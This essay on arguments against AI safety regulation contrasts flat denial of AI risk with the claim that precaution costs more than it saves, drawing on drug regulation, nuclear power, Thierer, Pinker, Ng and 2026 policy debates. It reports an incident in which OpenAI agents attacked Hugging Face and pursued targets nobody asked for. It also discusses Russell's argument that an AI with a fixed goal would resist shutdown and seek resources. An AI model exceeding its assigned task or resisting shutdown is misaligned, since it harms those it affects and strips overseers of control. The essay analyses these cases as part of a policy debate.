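# From denying AI risk to arguing that precaution costs more than the risk

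## What the argument from the cost of precaution claims

AI safety measures are laws, company rules and technical practices meant to keep advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. The harms range from cyberattacks and help with biological weapons to the loss of human control over AI systems. The most extreme are human extinction and a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future, and the risk of either is called existential risk. People have opposed safety measures on two main grounds, which are easy to confuse but call for quite different replies.

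Flat denial is the claim that advanced AI poses no catastrophic risk worth acting on, because a catastrophe is impossible or too remote to matter, or because the idea of one rests on a confusion about what AI is. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, gave a well-known example in 2015. In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said that he spent no time on keeping AI from turning evil, just as he spent none on overpopulation on Mars. He thought Mars might be crowded one day, but not for hundreds of years.

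The cost-of-precaution argument is that a safety measure would cause more harm than it prevents, whether or not the risk exists. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave a stark version in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", as quoted by 404 Media. Someone can accept this without thinking that AI is safe, just as a doctor can believe that a drug is dangerous but that withholding it will kill more patients than giving it.

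### Weighing a measure against its cost

The difference between the two objections is easiest to see in a comparison that applies to any costly protection, flood walls and vaccines included. A safety measure is worth its cost when

Δp × L > C

The letter p is the probability of a catastrophe if nobody adopts the measure. Δp, read "delta p", is the amount by which the measure lowers that probability. L is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and C is what people give up by adopting the measure. L and C must be measured in the same unit, whether lives, years of life or money.

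Suppose, with invented figures, that a testing rule would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people from 3% to 2%. Then Δp is 0.01 and L is eight billion lives. Their product is 80 million lives, so the rule is worth having if it would lead to the loss of fewer lives than that. L is larger on an impersonal view, which also includes people who might exist in the future, than on a person-affecting view, which includes only people who already exist.

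Flat denial is the claim that p is practically zero. A measure cannot lower a probability by more than the whole of it, so Δp would be practically zero too, and even a measure with a small C would be a waste. A large part of the appeal is that nobody needs to work out C. But when L is this big, it isn't enough to think a catastrophe unlikely, because p has to be smaller than C divided by L. If the testing rule above caused a million deaths, p would have to be below one in 8,000 before flat denial could defeat the rule without further argument.

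*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models how a benevolent planner would trade economic growth against the risk of extinction. It treats the views of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose estimates are at the very bottom of the expert range, as consistent with setting two of its risk probabilities at 1% each. Even at those probabilities, the planner would still give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the danger. That figure probably overstates the case for precaution, because the model assumes that the sacrifice eliminates the risk entirely. A real measure that removed a tenth of the risk would justify a much smaller sacrifice.

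The cost-of-precaution argument need not dispute p. Some people who make it hold that C is large, and others that Δp is small, since a measure may do little good even where the danger is real. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and now wants slower development, thinks this was true of the pause that campaigners sought in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that researchers could not have learned much about the faults that matter from the weak models of that time, so it was unclear what anyone would have done with the extra time. For the far more capable models of 2026, he believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Slowing down is much the same measure in both years, but his estimate of Δp is now higher.

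A rival can reduce Δp to zero or make it negative. Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* argued that even if companies in every democratic country stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. If a rival then builds an equally dangerous system at about the same time, the measure has changed nothing and Δp is roughly zero. If the rival is less careful than the company that stopped, the probability of catastrophe goes up, so Δp is negative and the measure fails even if it costs nothing. This version of the objection assumes that the risk is real, because a careless rival can only raise the chance of catastrophe if such systems are dangerous.

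Δp is specific to each measure, so people who agree that the danger is serious can still disagree widely about it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an agreement that includes China is probably necessary. If that is right, a slowdown in the United States alone has a modest Δp, even if companies carry it out sincerely.

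In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) makes the more basic objection that Amodei asserts, without arguing, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. The objection has some force, and it also applies to critics of safety measures. Delays and compliance costs leave records, but nobody can observe how much a rule lowered the chance of something that didn't happen.

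### Lives, growth and the lead over China

Opponents of safety measures have three different losses in mind when they call C large.

The most emotive cost is death from diseases that AI would have cured sooner. Economists would call this an opportunity cost of delay, meaning the benefits that would have arrived earlier without it. Advocates of slower development take this cost seriously too. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The number of deaths that belongs in C depends on the precautionary measure. A rule that holds back only frontier models, the most capable or nearly the most capable of their time, adds deaths to the extent that the cures need those models rather than the systems hospitals and laboratories already have. Attributing a year's deaths from disease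 to a year's delay requires showing that the cures would have come a year sooner.

Forgone economic growth is a broader loss. The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes, argues that regulation aimed at existential risk will obstruct progress that "delivers extraordinary benefits". The size of those benefits has to be assumed. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes growth of 30% a year, which it calls optimistic, and even then the planner in its model accepts only a little danger. In one scenario, the chance of immediate extinction is 0.003%, and doom may also come 50 years later if people lose the ability to correct the AI. The planner goes ahead only if the probability of losing that ability is below 1.2%. So a very large C does not by itself show that precaution is a mistake. It also matters whether a measure delays growth or prevents it, because after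 a temporary slowdown most of the gains still arrive later, though only for people who are alive then.

The third loss is the United States' advantage over China. President Donald Trump warned in a CBS interview in November 2026 that regulation must not leave the country in "a deep second position" to China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). The argument has persuaded officials in Washington for years. Andreessen told Fortune (2023) that officials became keen for American companies to succeed as soon as China came up in conversations about AI policy.

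Losing a lead to China is harder to place in the comparison than disease or growth, because it can enter twice. The military and economic power that the United States would give up is part of C, and the danger from a system that a Chinese developer builds with less care is part of Δp. Both may be real, but a writer who puts the same harm in both places counts it twice. The three losses also have no natural common unit. Adding early deaths, lost income and a weaker position against a rival state requires deciding how many dollars a life is worth and how many lives a lead is worth, and much of the disagreement about C is about those values.

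### From disclosure rules to a permanent ban

"Precaution" covers measures whose costs differ enormously.

| Measure | What developers must do | Main source of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure rule | Publish safety plans and report incidents | Staff time, some loss of secrecy |
| Required testing | Check a model for dangerous abilities, often with outside auditors | Fees, some delay to each release |
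| Licensing | Obtain official permission before training or release | Longer delay, a barrier to small firms |
| Liability | Pay for harm that their systems cause | Insurance, damages, useful products that firms hold back |
| Pause | Halt training or deployment of the most capable systems for a limited time | The benefits of newer systems during that time, perhaps the lead over rivals |
| Permanent ban | Never build systems above some level of capability | The benefits of those systems for good |

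C mostly rises down this list, though liability doesn't fit neatly because its cost depends on how much harm occurs and how courts treat it. A ban would forfeit every cure advanced AI might bring, which is a serious objection to a ban but has almost no bearing on a rule that makes a company publish its safety plan. Supporters of low-cost measures have a similar problem, because a rule that costs little may also achieve little, and a small Δp can make even a low-cost rule not worth adopting.

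Much of the argument in late 2026 concerns proposals that fall between testing and a pause. Amodei's outline for legislation has five parts: risk assessments; testing and auditing; outside evaluators who work inside each company with an employee's access; a speed limit on AI systems building their own successors; and "pacing". By pacing he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe, with outsiders confirming it, while training and technical progress continue. He still calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Development would resume, as slowly as the race allows, only if the talks fail and China seems set on racing. An opponent who treats both plans simply as "slowing down AI" will get C badly wrong for at least one of them.

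Not everyone accepts that pacing has a large cost. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, puts the idea in a subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". If careful development avoids failures that would have set the whole field back, C is small, and over a long enough period it might even be negative. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, concedes that there is a cost but thinks caution is worth it. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) quotes him as writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

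The range of measures also matters to anyone who distrusts the cost-benefit calculation itself. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, which argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI, distinguishes cost-benefit analysis from cost-effectiveness. Cost-benefit analysis tests whether protection is worth its cost, as the comparison of Δp × L with C does. Cost-effectiveness analysis takes the level of protection as given and identifies the cheapest way to reach it. On the paper's reading, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a prominent critic of strong forms of precaution, requires only cost-effectiveness where the possible damage is catastrophic. A government that followed him would still have reason to prefer testing to a ban if testing gave the same protection for less, but it would not first have to put a price on extinction.

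### Both objections at once

Since 2023, the emphasis has shifted from flat denial of AI risk to the cost-of-precaution argument, but many writers use both. McGinnis cites the benefits of AI and also remarks that "there is no consensus that we face existential risks". Andreessen opens his June 2023 essay, published on the website of his investment firm, a16z, by saying that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it", which both denies the risk and claims a benefit.

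Within eight weeks, Trump went back and forth between denying the risk and arguing from the cost of precaution. On September 13, 2026, he acknowledged a need for some regulation but worried about ceding America's edge, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). The next day he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said only China was happy about the campaign against AI. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, notes that he also argued in the same series of posts that a slowdown would squander the American lead. By the CBS interview in November, he was describing the dangers as manageable and said he didn't "mind guardrails".

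Someone can make both objections without contradiction, just as a lawyer can argue that a client never signed a contract and that the contract was void anyway. But the two objections are in tension. C is enormous only if AI becomes powerful enough to cure most diseases or decide a contest between great powers, while denial has often rested on how weak AI is. When Ng repeated the Mars comparison in a written answer, he supported it by saying that AI "is still very limited". Anyone who makes both objections needs a reason to expect that AI will be immensely capable and stay under control.

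Andreessen assures readers that AI is "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". In July 2026, however, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and by Amodei's account went after targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so the episode is little evidence of how likely a catastrophe is, but it does count against the assurance that people control AI simply because they own it.

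## The case against precaution before ChatGPT, from medicines to early AI policy

The argument that precaution can do more harm than the danger it guards against is at least fifty years old. Economists and political scientists developed it in disputes over medicines, chemicals and nuclear power, and writers on technology policy applied it to AI in the 2010s, when very powerful AI still seemed far off. Its usual target is the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which lack of proof of harm is no reason to withhold protection. These rules differ so much that a strong criticism of one may not apply to another at all.

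### Who has to prove what

Governments adopted the best-known weak version of the precautionary principle as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, a government may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Principle 15 doesn't require the maker of a product to prove anything, and people who want a measure must still make a case that the threat is serious and the measure cost-effective.

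The strong version of the precautionary principle comes from a meeting of 32 scientists, lawyers, activists and treaty negotiators at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, in January 1998. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened the meeting, published the text in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). Any threat of harm to health or the environment triggers the principle, and whoever proposes an activity has to show that it is safe, instead of the public having to show that it is dangerous. The organisers complained that cost-benefit analysis gives new products the benefit of the doubt and leaves victims to prove the damage afterwards. When the evidence is inconclusive, the Wingspread rule therefore decides against the innovator, whereas the Rio rule leaves a government free to act.

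The Rio rule keeps the cost, C, in the comparison with Δp × L, because measures have to be cost-effective. The Wingspread statement has no such limit. It calls for examining all the alternatives, including no action, which might bring cost back in, but it doesn't specify how much weight cost should have.

### What the 1962 drug law cost

American drug law put the burden of proof on the innovator long before Wingspread, so it was a good case for measuring the drawbacks of doing so. Manufacturers already had to show that a new drug was safe. In 1962 Congress also made them prove to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it worked, gave the agency power over clinical trials, and removed the 180-day limit on its decisions. The economist Sam Peltzman asked whether patients had gained from these changes.

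Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, first estimated how many new drugs the law had kept off the market. His model predicted the number of new drugs each year from the size of the market and the number of drugs already on sale. It accounted for about 80% of the variation between 1948 and 1962. For 1963 to 1970, it predicted about 41 new chemical entities a year (drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had sold before), but the actual average was 16.

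Losing new drugs would be good news if they were useless, so Peltzman looked for signs that doctors and patients had been wasting their money. If exaggerated claims had fooled them before 1962, demand for new drugs should have dropped as they learned from experience. Demand hardly dropped, and new chemical entities introduced in 1960–62 had 8.3% of their markets both one year and four years after introduction.

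He then estimated the loss in dollars using consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Patients lost $300–400 million a year in benefits from drugs that never appeared, and about $50 million more because old drugs faced less competition. A generous estimate of the savings on ineffective drugs was $100–150 million, which Peltzman thought he should cut by more than half. The net effect was like a 5–10% tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

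Some of the evidence is less clear than the main result. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, which implies a somewhat smaller effect than the model does. Peltzman explained the difference by arguing that the American law also discouraged British firms, because they sold drugs in America too. He also used evaluations by the American Medical Association to sort drugs. On a deliberately harsh reading of these, 16 of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 were of unproven value or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of the 94 from 1964–70. The proportion halved, but Peltzman considered the statistical evidence too weak to credit the law with making new drugs more reliable. By his figures, patients would still have lost overall even if the law had eliminated this waste.

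Peltzman left drug safety to a separate study, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to apply this one to AI. He wrote that his analysis was "inadequate when applied to unusually harmful or beneficial drugs", though he reported that the other study made the 1962 law look even worse. The law passed largely because of thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. But the FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the old rules, so it is a weak argument for the 1962 law and a much better one for requiring evidence of safety before sale, which the older law already did.

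More recent evidence partly supports Peltzman. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also finds that lighter rules for generic drugs after 2017 discouraged innovation, though patients gained more from cheaper medicines than they lost. Deregulation can therefore reduce innovation and still benefit patients, so the number of new products is a poor measure of the harm a rule does.

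### Trial, error and the risks of doing nothing

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general argument in a letter written days after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Trial Without Error*, Wildavsky (1979) objected to the demand that nobody try anything without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that this demand rules out almost everything new, because people can rarely know how new things will turn out. He thought it also makes people less safe over time, because early versions of a technology are unreliable and engineers improve them by finding out what goes wrong. His 1988 book added that old hazards keep killing people when nobody develops the technology that would have reduced them.

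Wildavsky also thought that safety spending uses up the wealth that keeps people healthy. Wildavsky and Wildavsky's *Risk and Safety* cites an estimate that a 15% rise in income does as much for a 45-year-old factory worker's safety as removing every workplace hazard. I'd be wary of that figure because health surely affects income too, since healthier people can earn more.

Wildavsky recommended relying mainly on resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it, rather than on anticipation, the attempt to predict and prevent harm. *Anticipation Versus Resilience* allows that anticipation is better only if people know what will go wrong, when, and how to stop it. But resilience assumes that enough people and institutions survive to recover, and Wildavsky didn't extend his argument to cases where they might not. In his letter, he favored guarding against the most likely or most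 dangerous evils, and limiting nuclear power if it ever came to dominate the energy supply. *Searching for Safety* agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. The case for trial and error is strongest where mistakes are small, visible and correctable.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein recast the objection as a logical one. Patients may die of the disease if a regulator keeps a new drug off the market, or of side effects if it approves the drug. A rule against creating any risk of harm therefore forbids both choices. Sunstein thought the strong precautionary principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some risks, especially new and vivid ones, and overlook others.

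A defender of the Wingspread statement can answer that it places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. That avoids the contradiction, but the defender must still explain why deaths from a new drug should count as worse than deaths from its absence. Sunstein's argument leaves people to compare the risks on both sides, so it doesn't favour innovators either. It hardly applies to the Rio rule, which is already limited to serious threats and cost-effective measures. Sunstein himself defended a narrower form of precaution against catastrophe.

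Max More, a philosopher in the transhumanist movement, which favours using technology to enhance human beings, went further in 2004 with his "proactionary principle". Under this principle, decision-makers should count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy, keep measures in proportion to the probability and size of the harm, and put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. This nearly reverses the Wingspread position and has the opposite weakness, because an activity goes ahead when the evidence is inconclusive, even if the possible loss is very large.

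### Did precaution kill nuclear power?

Critics of precaution often point to nuclear power. In the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, the technology policy analyst Adam Thierer calls it "the ultimate example" of an industry that precautionary regulation eliminated. They argue that nuclear power is much safer than the fossil fuels it would have replaced, and that regulation kept it from replacing more of them.

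The first step is strong. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. A larger nuclear industry would therefore probably have saved more people.

The second step is harder to establish. Safety rules did raise the cost of American reactors, particularly when regulators changed the requirements during construction. But utilities were cancelling orders before Three Mile Island. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil shock, high interest rates raised the cost of projects that took many years to finish, and cheap natural gas later became an easier alternative. In a 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that he expected nuclear power to lose out if it cost more than its competitors.

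To estimate how many deaths regulation caused, a researcher would need to work out how many more reactors utilities would have completed under lighter rules and which power stations those reactors would have replaced, then subtract the deaths from any accidents the rules prevented. The 1.84 million figure does not measure this. The industry also survives, generating nearly a fifth of American electricity. Nuclear power is good evidence that avoiding a frightening risk can leave people exposed to a deadlier one, but much weaker evidence about how much of that harm regulators caused.

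### Thierer's default and its exception

Thierer (2014) brought these ideas together in *Permissionless Innovation*, a short book for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre at George Mason University. The book starts from the claim that laws guarding against every worst case prevent the best cases from ever happening. The loss is easy to miss because people can't see the products that nobody was allowed to make. His main example is the internet, where the American government prohibited commercial use until 1989. Few people at the time could have known they were missing search engines and online shops.

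Thierer next argues that people adapt by developing new habits and social norms, and that they often solve a problem before a legislature could. Where they need help, he prefers education, social pressure, self-regulation and lawsuits under existing law to requiring prior approval. He concludes that the default should be "innovation allowed", with the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology in advance.

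The internet is a favourable example, because most early mistakes on the web were easy to correct. The default is harder to defend for a technology whose first serious mistake might leave no chance to correct it. In the expanded edition of *Permissionless Innovation*, Thierer (2016) added a section on when precaution does make sense, which he says was readers' main question. He says it might make sense when harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He gives restrictions on uranium and bazookas as obvious examples, and says that benefit-cost analysis should decide particular cases.

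Taken strictly, the five conditions would exclude his own examples. Most bazooka owners would probably never fire at anyone, and one who did would commit a terrible crime rather than cause a catastrophe for society. The conditions also fit badly with benefit-cost analysis, in which a very large loss can make up for a low probability. The hypothetical testing rule was worth up to 80 million lives, even though the 3% danger it reduced was not "highly probable".

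If AI killed everyone, the harm would by definition be tangible, irreversible and catastrophic. But it is hard to show that such a harm is probable and immediate while there is still time to prevent it. An asteroid due to hit the Earth in thirty years isn't an immediate threat, but a government that waited until it became one would have lost the chance to deflect it. Testing rules, international agreements and technical safeguards for AI also take years to put in place.

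Some dangers from AI could meet all five conditions early enough for someone to act. If testers found that a finished model gave a known terrorist group the last piece of help it needed to make a biological weapon, the developer could still withhold the model. Loss of control is less likely to be so clear in advance. Attacks like the one by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 show that systems can pursue targets nobody chose, but they don't establish that a catastrophe is highly probable, and a more capable system might behave well until it had the means to do serious damage. Insisting on all five conditions would probably mean acting too late to prevent that kind of danger.

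Thierer has a reason to be strict about evidence, because opponents could block almost any technology if a harm only had to be conceivable. But a government can require less evidence for a less burdensome measure, such as mandatory incident reports, than for a ban. Thierer's position is partly compatible with this, since he writes of applying "a light version" of the principle. He discussed existential risk from AI at greater length in a 2023 report.

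### From Mercatus to the White House

By 2017 Thierer was applying the same default to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, he, O'Sullivan and Russell compare AI with the commercial internet of the 1990s and blame Hollywood for much of the public's fear. They warn that anyone's ability to forecast AI is limited, so the feared harms may never arrive. That is true, but the same uncertainty applies to the benefits, which they call too great to lose to bad policy.

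In Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, Thierer and Andrea Castillo O'Sullivan measure the harm from regulatory delay in lives, whereas Peltzman had measured it mostly in dollars. They say that the FDA's slow approval of misoprostol, a drug for gastric ulcers, led to up to 15,000 deaths. For driverless cars, they cite a Mercatus model in which a regulatory delay of 5% leads to 15,500 additional deaths and a delay of 25% leads to 112,400. The driverless-car figures are only as reliable as the assumptions that the cars would be ready, that they would be far safer than human drivers, and that regulation was what delayed them.

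In the article, Thierer and O'Sullivan recommended relying on courts, insurers and industry standards, with "targeted, limited" laws for the hardest problems. They made an exception for applications that pose "true and immediate threats to society", such as killer robots and other existential threats. They therefore accepted that some AI might need control in advance, but the exception covered little in practice because they thought self-directing AI was still far away and described the dangers of most applications as imagined.

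The idea reached federal policy in January 2020, when the White House published ten principles for agencies that wanted to regulate AI, including a requirement for a cost-benefit analysis before any new regulation. In The Regulatory Review's *Will the White House’s AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, Abigail Slater, then an executive at Fox Corporation, called the principles a "clear win" for permissionless innovation. She thought that competition with China had been an important consideration. She weighed lost jobs and threats to privacy against that win but didn't mention catastrophe.

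Requiring a cost-benefit analysis before regulating puts the burden of proof on the regulator, even though the analysis sounds neutral. Regulators can manage that burden for a familiar harm with years of records, such as car accidents. For a new kind of catastrophe, they most need to know how much a rule would reduce the risk, which is the hardest number to supply. A rule can therefore fail the test either because it is useless or because nobody can yet measure its effect.

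Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University objected to how advocates of permissionless innovation described their opponents. According to the Emotional AI Lab's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they argued that policymakers in the United States and Britain were treating precaution as Luddism, a blanket hostility to new technology, to advance a libertarian agenda. They called the choice between innovation and regulation false. The European Union's draft AI law, for example, proposed to ban a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and leave many others to voluntary codes and transparency rules.

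Rosner and Bakir have a point that the precautionary principle is caricatured. Thierer's book defines it as a demand that innovators prove they will cause no harm, which is much closer to the Wingspread Statement than to the Rio Declaration, and mocks "Chicken Little" thinking. But Thierer also allows exceptions, and a libertarian motive wouldn't make his estimates of the cost of precaution wrong. The European draft combines bans and light rules in one law, but Rosner and Bakir's reply doesn't settle whether the bans prevent enough harm to justify their costs.

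## Critics who denied the risk outright, 2014 to 2022

Thierer and O'Sullivan could treat existential threats as a narrow exception because they thought self-directing AI was still far away. Other writers of the period argued that nobody needed to act on such threats at all. Many were answering the public warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, or *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that machines much more intelligent than people could destroy humanity.

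The critics made four claims, often several at once: that such machines are impossible, that they are too far off to matter, that they would have no harmful goals, and that people would correct them before they did serious damage. If any of these claims held, p was practically zero, at least for the time being, and there was no need to estimate AI's benefits or the cost of a safety measure. But each claim needs its own evidence, and "not near" is much weaker than "not possible", because fast progress can make "not near" false.

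### Impossible or incoherent

Few critics said outright that superhuman AI could not exist. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) pointed to one example, a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford. The report said that superhuman robots were not "on the horizon or probably even possible", and Russell complained that it offered no argument for this. Such an argument would have to show that no physical arrangement of matter can outperform a human brain, and it is hard to see how it could.

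In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote that thinking is a kind of computation, so a machine could in principle match and exceed the human mind. But he doubted that anyone would ever have enough economic reason to build one. He argued that a machine that drives or predicts epidemics doesn't need the rest of human psychology, just as inventors of the car had no need to copy the horse.

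Three years later, Pinker was more dismissive in his book *Enlightenment Now*. *We're told to fear robots* (2018), a Popular Science article adapted from the book, calls the concept of artificial general intelligence "barely coherent". It describes intelligence as a collection of tools for particular problems and argues that knowledge comes from testing explanations against the world, which faster chips can't do alone. Pinker also said he knew of no project to build a general intelligence, although the AI company DeepMind had been openly trying to build one for years.

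Russell answered a similar argument by the technology writer Kevin Kelly with the example of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than people, so the two species don't fit on a single scale of intelligence either. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people let them. To be dangerous, an AI would only need to be better than people at whatever matters for getting and keeping control.

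Pinker's point does count against a sudden takeover. He quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who observed that an AI with a design for a better processor would still need factories, energy and imported materials to make it. Those requirements are a good reason to expect self-improvement to take time, but not to expect it to stop.

### Too far off to work on

In a 2015 interview, Ng compared AI risk to overpopulation on Mars because he thought dangerous AI was far off. He said he saw no realistic path from the software of the day to AI that turned evil, and that human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". As evidence, he said that English-to-Chinese translation systems had processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said dangerous AI might come in hundreds or thousands of years,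 but admitted that he didn't know.

According to Fortune (2016), he conceded that robots might one day be intelligent enough to worry about, and he didn't object to committees studying the question as long as he didn't have to join one.

Ng also said that the danger was so distant that he didn't know how to work on it productively. That is closer to a claim about Δp than about p, and it resembles Amodei's later view that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. It is probably the stronger part of Ng's argument, because safety researchers in 2015 had no systems like today's to study. But it doesn't show that all early work was useless. Russell replied that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. Ng therefore had to show that there was more than enough time to prepare before the danger arrived, and he didn't estimate how long preparing would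 take. Russell also thought the Mars analogy was misleading, since nobody was moving billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable.

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter with a survey. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent his single question to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for sustained contributions to the field. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when they thought "we will achieve" it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

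| When superintelligence would arrive | Fellows who chose this | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0 | 0% |
| After 10 to 25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| More than 25 years from now | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review that September, in an article headed "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He combined the last two groups into a single figure of 92%, treating anything over 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* repeats that figure and quotes one Fellow who expected superintelligence to take centuries, "But not never."

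Russell had been one of the respondents. He had chosen "more than 25 years" and was surprised that Etzioni took this to mean he saw no threat. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it would be dangerous. The same answers could have supported a headline that 75% of experts considered superintelligence inevitable. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom had never claimed it was imminent. Bostrom's survey of the most cited AI researchers did ask about consequences, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity.

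Dafoe and Russell were right about Etzioni's survey question. Its format also hid how likely Fellows thought earlier superintelligence was, since a Fellow who saw a one-in-four chance of it within 25 years would probably still have ticked "more than 25 years". But the figure from Bostrom's survey is weaker than it sounds, because it combines "on balance bad" outcomes with existential catastrophe. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He stood by the value of the data and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work.

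A later survey by Katja Grace and colleagues is better evidence of what researchers thought, because it included direct questions about the risk. The blog Slate Star Codex reported that 63% of respondents considered work on the problem less valuable than other work in the field at that time, and only about 8% considered it more valuable. The blog interpreted this to mean that researchers found the danger plausible but saw little point in working on it yet. If so, most of Etzioni's colleagues weren't alarmed, as he said, but he was wrong to infer that they saw no threat.

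In 2020 Etzioni wrote an article describing what would change his mind. *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints it with a critic's comments. Etzioni named four "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of gas: AI that formulates its own learning problems, human-level self-driving, AI doctors with the broad abilities of human ones, and a program that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic. He wrote that Ng was "entirely correct" until these began to appear, and that there would still be "ample time" afterward to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

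The critic mostly agreed with the list, but noted that a canary is a poor reason to wait if its death means human-level AI is close. Etzioni's argument required a long gap between the warning and the danger, but he didn't argue that there would be one. He also compared planning for unlikely catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell justifies belief in God. That objection works against arguments that multiply a minute probability by an infinite loss, but not if the probability is more like that of a house fire, which people insure against without assuming the loss would be infinite.

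### No reason to dominate anyone

Pinker's best-known argument is that intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal, and that the goal itself has to come from somewhere else. People often want to dominate rivals and gather resources because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains. Engineers design AI, so he argues that nothing about its intelligence would make it want to conquer anyone. It could just as well resemble the shmoos of Al Capp's comic strip, which cheerfully cook themselves for people to eat. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* makes much the same evolutionary argument, and Andreessen's 2023 claim that the fear of AI is a "category error" is similar.

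Pinker's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that an intelligent machine must want power, but Bostrom didn't think that. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which is very nearly Pinker's premise. Bostrom and Pinker disagree about what follows from it. Russell argues that a machine with a harmless objective would still avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the objective if it is off, and that it would seek resources for the same reason. Pinker therefore had to show that ordinary goals don't give a capable system reasons to resist control. Russell's conclusion, however, assumes a machine that pursues a fixed objective and plans far enough ahead to see people as an obstacle.

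Pinker addressed the danger of a badly chosen goal. In the standard examples, an AI told to make paper clips turns everything into paper clips, and an AI told to control the water behind a dam floods a town. He called these stories self-refuting because they require an AI smart enough to rearrange matter but unable to understand what people meant. He argued that understanding a request in context is part of intelligence.

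Pinker was right that capable systems would get better at understanding what people mean, and misunderstanding is now a less convincing route to disaster than it was in 2018. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, just as a con artist understands a victim. If goals are separate from intelligence, as Pinker says, then an intelligent system won't necessarily have the goal of doing what people meant.

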